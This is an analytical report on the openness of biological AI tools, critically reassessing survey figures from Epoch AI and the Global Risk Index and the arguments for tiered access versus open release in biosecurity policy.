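Universities produced the vast majority of the publicly documented models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, followed by research institutes and then companies. Frontier LLMs, by contrast, come mostly from large companies, and cost is one likely reason for the difference. Zakaria points out that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing resources and open datasets, which a university group can usually manage.

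Epoch AI describes this ranking in words and doesn't give percentages. It also has information on organisations for only 865 of the 1,196 models (72%), because it identified developers through their papers and the records don't always list them. If universities produced, for example, 80% of those 865 models (692), their share of the whole database could be anywhere from 58% to 86%, depending on who made the other 331. That would still be a majority, so the missing data probably doesn't change which group ranks first.

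Companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable models than in the full database. Epoch AI calls this a reversal and suggests that the most visible and impactful models tend to come from industry. That is plausible, but frontier LLMs probably account for 22 of the 72, and nearly all of those presumably come from companies. If companies made 40 of the notable models (56%), for example, including all 22 LLMs, they would have made 18 of the 50 notable biology models (36%).

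Epoch AI's definition of "notable" also favours some companies. Its list of notable creators includes a few famous universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple, and smaller biology companies such as Profluent and Chai Discovery. A group at a less famous university would have to qualify in another way. The selection rule could therefore explain some of the companies' prominence.

### What the inventories can say about openness

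Epoch AI's percentages for open code, data and weights combine all developers. The public file for its 2026 database has columns for organisations and accessibility, but the published list of columns includes none for type of developer. To compare universities with companies, a reader would first have to sort the organisations by hand.

Manlangit and colleagues tried to sort protein engineering models by country, using the country of each paper's corresponding author, the person who handles questions about the paper. They were able to do this for 103 of 361 models, or 29%. Sorting by type of developer could work better, since Epoch AI has organisation data for more models than that, but it would still take a lot of manual work.

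Epoch AI's earlier list records the type of developer for 355 of its 368 models, but records access to the model for only 87. Between 74 (355 + 87 − 368) and 87 models therefore have both. The list divides developers into six categories: academia, industry, non-profits, research collectives and two kinds of collaboration. That leaves fewer than 15 models per category on average, from a list that already favours prominent models.

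Zakaria's slides on the Global Risk Index break tools down by category, release date and country, but not by type of developer. Outsiders can't sort the tools by developer themselves because the team didn't name the finalists. RAND plans for the index's successor to identify "sectors" that need closer scrutiny. This might include a split between universities and companies, but RAND doesn't define "sectors".

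#### What the overall percentages imply

The overall percentages set upper and lower limits on the rate at which university models have some part open. If universities made a share u of all models, and a share a of all models have some part open, then the university rate is at most a/u, which would require every open model to come from a university. The rate is at least (a − (1 − u))/u, or zero if that is negative, which would require every model from anyone else to be open.

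This table uses Epoch AI's percentages for its 1,196 models and assumes, purely as an example, that universities made 75% of them.

| Part recorded as open | All models | University models | Everyone else's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 44–77% | 0–100% |
| Data | 46% | 28–61% | 0–100% |
| Training code | 28% | 4–37% | 0–100% |
| Weights | 23% | 0–31% | 0–92% |

On this assumption, fewer than a third of university models have open weights on record, even if no company or research institute released any. If universities made 90% of the models, at most 26% of university models would have open weights on record. Epoch AI's records probably miss many public weights, so the real share could be higher. But the records don't support the idea that universities usually release complete, working tools.

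Readers can learn almost nothing about companies from these percentages, because the database contains too few company models to affect the totals much. The percentages would be about the same whether nearly all of those models were open or none were.

### Why a simple comparison could mislead

If someone sorted the database by developer and found that company models were less open, frontier LLMs could explain part of the gap. Suppose companies made 60 of the models, including 22 frontier LLMs without open weights and 38 biology models, 23% of which had open weights. Only about 9 of the 60, or 15%, would then have open weights. Universities would look more open if 23% of their biology models had open weights, even though companies released biology models at the same rate.

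Other general-purpose systems from companies could have a similar effect. Google let a small group of scientists test its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on a language model, according to the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*. NTI reports that some companies' policies limit how quickly the public can get agents that use biological tools. These decisions matter for biosecurity, but they don't show how a company would release a protein structure predictor.

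Differences in model size could instead make companies look more open than universities in a count of open weights, even if university tools were just as easy to get working. University models are probably smaller on average, so their developers have less reason to publish weights, whereas companies can afford to train large, general models that other people would want to adapt.

The date of a survey can also affect its results, because developers often loosen their terms over time. AlphaFold 2 initially had a non-commercial licence, which DeepMind later relaxed. OpenFold3's developers released a preview in October 2025 but didn't publish the training data until March 2026. If the company models in a sample are newer than the university ones, they could look more closed just because their developers have had less time to release everything.

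#### Models with more than one kind of developer

Many papers have authors from both universities and companies, so surveys need a rule for classifying them. In Epoch AI's earlier list, a model counts as a collaboration if at least 30% of the authors come from each side. A paper with seven university authors and three company authors is a collaboration that leans towards academia, while one with eight and two would presumably count as academia alone.

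Counting authors is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't show who paid for the computing or decided how to release the model. The two company authors could easily have done either, as could an organisation with no authors on the paper.

It can be hard to classify a tool as a university's or a company's. For example, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design developed a recent protein design model jointly with NVIDIA (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*). The release followed a computing grant to the institute from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A survey could reasonably label this model as academic, as a collaboration, or as two separate contributions.

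#### Tools that companies never publish

The largest problem is probably that inventories leave out tools that companies never described in public. If companies have published 60 tools, opened 30 of them, and kept another 60 unpublished, the measured rate of openness is 50% but the true rate is 25%. University researchers also keep some tools to themselves, but their careers depend on publishing. Leaving out unpublished tools therefore probably makes companies look more open than they are.

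Leaving out in-house tools doesn't matter for counting what the public can download. But Guerra's remark was about all the tools that drug companies generate, so an inventory built from published papers can't test it.

### Cases that fit, and cases that don't

Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo fits the common claim well, since only selected researchers can use it. The company may restrict access because it is concerned about misuse, but the reason could also be commercial, since the proteins AlphaProteo designs stick to a chosen target and are useful as drugs.

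Google DeepMind was fairly frank about its commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told *Nature* that it had to balance making the model accessible to scientists with its parent company Alphabet's desire to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* quotes Kohli and reports that over 1,000 people signed a letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the paper with so little detail about the model. DeepMind then promised to release the weights for academic use within six months.

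But the same company had been much more open with AlphaFold 2. It published the weights, though not the training code or all of the training data. So you can't predict how openly a developer will release its next tool just from knowing that it's a company.

Companies have released some of the ESM family of protein models openly and restricted others. Meta released ESM-2 openly. ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2 are the basis for 65 of the 253 fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, so at least a quarter of those models were built on company releases. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, later published a small version of ESM3 but restricted access to larger ones. A survey that lists each version separately would count some versions of ESM3 as open company releases and others as restricted.

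The newest models in the family, ESMC and ESMFold2, come from Biohub, a non-profit that made them freely available in May 2026, along with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures (Biohub, 2026). Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, co-founded Biohub (GEN, *Biohub Releases Protein Biology World Model to Address Disease*). It has access to far more money than a typical university laboratory and doesn't depend on selling its models, which may explain how it can build something this large and give it away.

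Evo 2 is a similar case. The Arc Institute, also a non-profit, released every part of the model but left certain viruses out of the training data. Grouping Biohub and the Arc Institute with universities would make academic models look larger and more open, while grouping them separately would make research institutes look exceptionally open because of a few rich organisations.

A university team can also start a company around its tool. An MIT laboratory released Boltz-1, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, in November 2024. The Boltz team has since set up a company, which says it will keep its models open and charge for services such as fine-tuning them on a customer's data. Understanding AI questions whether this will last, because the company will be under pressure to earn as much as it can. Other companies, including ByteDance and Chai Discovery, also released their own versions of AlphaFold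 3 within months of its paper.

University researchers don't always share their tools either. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that academics working on how proteins bind to potential drugs have often kept their code private because they hoped to make money from it. Wilke thinks this has held the field back for decades.

OpenFold3 fits the claim least well, because drug companies help pay for it. The OpenFold Consortium, which describes itself as a non-profit group of academic and industry partners, has released the model's weights, inference code, training code and training data. That makes OpenFold3 fully open by Epoch AI's four-component standard. A survey could classify it under academia, non-profits or collaborations, and its openness would count towards whichever group the survey chose.

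### Why drug companies pay for open tools

Drug companies support OpenFold even though they usually guard their intellectual property closely. The main reason seems to be that they didn't want to depend on Google, whose terms for AlphaFold 3 excluded them.

OpenFold began in 2021, when Mohammed AlQuraishi, Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz set out to recreate the parts of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind hadn't released. One was a large set of alignments, tables that line up related proteins to show a model which amino acids tend to change together. DeepMind had calculated its alignments from public data, and OpenFold produced its own set using four million hours of donated computing time. In June 2022, OpenFold announced that drug companies would help fund further research.

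OpenFold3 was a bigger project. An OpenFold staff member told Understanding AI that it had probably used about $17 million of computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone cost around $15 million to make. Understanding AI suggests dividing the $17 million among the 37 members, which comes to about $460,000 each. Members didn't pay that amount, because many donors provided the computing, but the figure shows why sharing the cost is attractive. Understanding AI reckons that sharing is cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic.

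The companies also get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities. In return, the academics get money to hire good software engineers. They also get donated computers that can run a large job for longer than the day or week that national laboratories often allow, and useful criticism from drug companies, which can test the models on private data that resemble real drug projects.

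According to Understanding AI, the companies would probably prefer to keep OpenFold's models to themselves. An open release is a compromise with the academics who build the models, and the companies lose fairly little by it because they make their money from drugs, not from selling structure predictors. A company like Isomorphic, which could license its model to others, has much more to lose. What a developer sells may therefore predict how it releases a tool better than whether it is a university or a company, although nobody has tested this across many tools.

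Drug companies are much less willing to share their data. The head of the software company Apheris told Science News that only about 2% of the structures in the public databases used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 show a protein paired with a drug-like molecule. Drug companies have thousands of these structures. OpenFold's Woody Sherman told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that "data is gold in drug discovery" and that a leak could wipe out years of work overnight.

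Five companies are training their own copies of OpenFold3 on their own data without handing the data over. Apheris combines the copies into a shared model, trained on about 20,000 protein–drug pairs in total, and the companies then train that model again. According to Understanding AI, only the companies that provide the data will get the resulting model.

The same companies can therefore support an open tool and use a closed, possibly better version of it. An inventory would list OpenFold3 as open, but would probably leave out any private versions that the companies don't describe in a paper.

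## What has been concluded from these figures, and do they support it?

Policy writers have used the surveys mainly to argue for tighter control of biological AI tools. The figures support one part of that argument by showing that anyone can download several of the tools that worry experts most. But they are poor evidence of how much harm those tools could do, and are easy to misread.

### How the figures spread

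The figures are probably best known from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In its chapter on biological risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. They also report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

Both sentences give the right denominators, although "highest-performing" is slightly imprecise, because the Global Risk Index team picked its 57 finalists partly for variety. The bigger problem is that the two percentages come from different samples. The 61.5% refers to the index's 13 Red tools, and the 3% to Epoch AI's first list, which covers tools of every kind. Bengio and colleagues attribute the second figure to "another study", but a hurried reader could easily assume both figures describe the same tools.

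The same chapter's key points include the claim that "most biological AI tools are open-weight", with no survey cited for it. Epoch AI's 2026 database, published two months later, lists open weights for only 23% of its 1,196 models. That is probably an undercount, but the claim would be true of this database only if about 35% of the models without an "open weights" tag had public weights that Epoch AI missed, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

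Chan and colleagues argue that because so many capable tools have open components, developers often choose to release them "by default rather than by deliberate risk assessment". A count of open tools can't show this, because developers might publish everything whether or not they had thought about misuse. Evo 2's developers clearly had, since they removed certain viruses from the training data before releasing the model.

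Epoch AI found that only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in its survey had a documented risk assessment before release, which is better evidence for Chan and colleagues' view. Even this figure leaves out assessments the developers didn't write down.

The reports that use this research aren't independent of the people who produced it. Richard Moulange helped compile the index and is in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Toby Webster, the index's first author, gave feedback on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for managed access. Sentinel Bio funded that framework and both of Epoch AI's databases. These ties aren't improper in such a small field, but seeing the 61.5% in several reports shouldn't make anyone more confident in it, because they all describe the same eight tools.

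### Four mistaken readings

The 61.5% figure is the share of Red tools that are fully open (eight of 13), and it can't be applied to all biological AI tools. Those eight are 14% of the 57 finalists and under 1% of the 1,131 tools in the index team's search. Nobody has published how many of the rest are fully open.

The finding that 97% of tools lack safeguards covers Epoch AI's whole first list, which includes many tools that could do little harm, so it doesn't show that 97% of dangerous tools lack them. Nobody has published how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards, and the number could be anything from none to all of them.

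The two figures can't be multiplied to conclude that about 60% of dangerous tools are both open and unprotected. That calculation assumes that Red tools have safeguards at the same 3% rate as the tools on Epoch AI's list, and that open tools are as likely to have them as closed ones, but neither is known to be true.

The fourth mistake is to apply the index's 23% to the whole field. That would give about 260 Red tools among the 1,131 in the search. But the finalists came from a shortlist of tools that might have frontier capabilities, so the rate among the others is presumably much lower. (Epoch AI's 23% for open weights is unrelated, and the match is a coincidence.)

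### The case for tighter access

The argument for tighter access is that worrying tools are already public, that nobody can take back a public release, and that the tools are becoming easier to operate. The 61.5% figure supports the first point, and the second doesn't depend on any survey.

Carter and Butchello propose matching access to a tool's risk level, with looser rules for tools that users reach through an API:

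| Risk level | Example | Who could get the full files | Who could use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, very low** | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| **2, low** | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| **3, medium** | A model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to avoid existing immunity, and probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
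| **4, high** | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

The checks get stricter at each level. An institutional email address might be enough at level 2, while level 3 could involve a video call and a review of the person's publications. At level 4, the developer would also verify the project plans, for example by checking grant documents. Carter and Butchello based these checks on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, although those companies are stricter about their riskiest orders.

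Only level 1 tools would be fully public under this framework. The eight fully open Red tools almost certainly belong at a higher level, because the framework takes its list of misuse scenarios from the index. So developers have probably released at least eight tools more openly than the framework would allow. Evo 2 might be another, since it's a general genome model and its files are public. But the framework can't do much about tools that are already public, so it would mainly affect future releases.

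RAND's August 2026 strategy covers more than AI tools. Axios reports that its nine measures include managing access to information, making weapon materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, wants tiered access to the datasets most useful for causing harm.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) explains that these limits would complement mandatory screening of DNA orders, because screening can miss things and some people don't need to order DNA. The surveys can't show how much dangerous data is public. Epoch AI's figure of 46% for open data covers all kinds of training data, most of which is probably harmless.

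Guerra also told Axios that AI hasn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. RAND's argument is therefore mostly about acting early and doesn't depend on today's open tools being able to produce a weapon.

#### Agents that can use the tools

Public files are of little use to someone who can't run them, but AI agents may be making them easier to run. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents based on language models. They found that the agents could begin interacting with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. This doesn't show that an agent could design anything dangerous, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing that separately.

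If agents keep improving, more people will be able to use the same public files, so a given rate of openness will matter more. But many of the most capable agents run on company servers, and nearly all the frontier LLMs in Epoch AI's database have safeguards. Such an agent could therefore refuse to help someone who relies on it to run an open tool, even though the tool itself has no safeguards. Open-weight language models offer less protection because they tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests and users can modify them.

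AI agents could also make managed access less effective. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools from public papers, data and software. If so, keeping a tool's files private would mostly delay misuse rather than prevent it.

### The case for openness

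Supporters of openness argue that the tools do a lot of good, that turning a design into a working organism is hard, and that there's little evidence the tools add to the risk of an attack.

Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarises a *Nature* feature on the dispute. It reports that many researchers expect biological AI to help defenders more than attackers, because the same software can quickly design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Rosetta Commons is a network of laboratories that develop protein design software, so it has an interest in the outcome.

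Restrictions could also most harm the scientists with the fewest resources, who often rely on open software to study disease. Carter and Butchello share this concern, noting that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They think a good API could help, and they want funders to provide cheap or free computing so that developers can afford to host one.

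The surveys don't measure any of these benefits. Epoch AI's count of fine-tuned models comes closest, because it shows that researchers build on each other's releases.

#### From a design to a working organism

Both sides can cite a recent experiment with viruses that infect bacteria. According to Common Dreams, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used a genome language model to generate hundreds of virus genomes, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the new viruses were over 90% similar to existing ones.

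Guerra treats the experiment as a warning, but notes that it took elite scientists with excellent equipment, and that AI models can't yet design viruses that infect humans. NTI reports that general biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. That is somewhat reassuring, but tools built for one task tend to do better, and some of the Red tools may be built this way.

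#### How strong is the evidence of risk?

The best-known sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), concluded that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. It also argued that AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful than experimental ones for some drug discovery methods, and that this suggested harmful uses would face similar limits.

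The paper first appeared in 2024, so this evidence is now fairly old and doesn't cover the virus experiment or recent agents. Newer studies of language models have mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which models without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. Teran reports that AI doesn't yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory work but helps a lot with computational biology, which is the kind of work biological AI tools do.

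Peppin and colleagues recommend that risk research focus more on models built for biology and less on general-purpose AI. Three of them (Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor) are also in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the people who cite the openness figures and the people who doubt the evidence of risk partly overlap.

### Exposure is not the same as risk

A count of open tools measures exposure, meaning how many tools the public can get. The risk that a tool adds also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse it and how much it improves their chances. A simple way to write this is:

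added risk = P(attempt) × [P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)] × harm

P means probability. None of the inventories measures any of these quantities. The index's capability scores come closest to the part in square brackets, but they rate what a tool can do, and the team didn't compare how people performed with and without it.

How much an open tool helps someone depends heavily on what they could do without it. If they can download another tool that does the same job, restricting one changes very little. An expert who could manage without AI also gains less from an open tool than a beginner who can get it to work.

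The difficulty of laboratory work is a good reason to think the overall risk is low, but the tools could still increase it. Suppose a tool raises someone's chance of producing a workable design from 20% to 60%, and their chance of completing the laboratory work is 5% either way. Their overall chance of success triples from 1% to 3%, though it is still small. A better tool might also reduce the number of designs they need to test, which would make the laboratory work easier.

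P(attempt) seems to be low, at least among people with the skills to carry out such attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But a virus that spread from person to person could do vastly more harm, so the risk could be serious even if P(attempt) is low.

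A lack of misuse reports about open biological tools would be only weak evidence that nobody misuses them, because the developer of a downloaded tool can't see what users do with it. Anthropic, by contrast, can monitor how people use its chatbot Claude. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made five such cases public. In each one, people concealed which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or toxin.

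Carter and Butchello say that many biological AI tools don't contribute significantly to biosecurity risk, and their framework places no restrictions on level 1 tools. A low safeguard rate is therefore not evidence of carelessness if most tools are at level 1.

### How much each figure helps either side

| Figure | Side it helps | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open | Tighter access | Quite a lot, because it shows that some of the most worrying tools are public. It doesn't show how much they would help an attacker. |
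| 47 of 57 finalists (82.5%) have at least one open component | Tighter access | A little, because one component may be useless on its own. |
| No correlation between capability and accessibility among the finalists | Tighter access | A little. Developers don't seem to hold back dangerous tools, but the sample is small. |
| 29 of 57 finalists (51%) need no immediate action | Openness | A moderate amount. Even in a group chosen partly for capability, about half raised no urgent concern. |
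| 23% of 1,196 models have open weights on record | Neither | It casts doubt on the claim that most tools have open weights, but many records are probably incomplete. |
| 3% of 375 tools on Epoch AI's first list, and 1.4% of 1,174 biology models in its second database, have safeguards | Tighter access | A little, because nobody knows how many of these tools need safeguards. |
| 253 of 1,196 models (21%) are fine-tuned from earlier ones | Openness | A little. It shows that researchers reuse models, but not what the results are worth. |

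The figures give more support to restricting a small group of tools than to restricting biological AI in general. Carter and Butchello don't propose general restrictions, and they expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. The strongest objection to their plan is therefore that some legitimate scientists would fail the checks or give up on them. The surveys can't show how often that would happen, because they count tools, not users.
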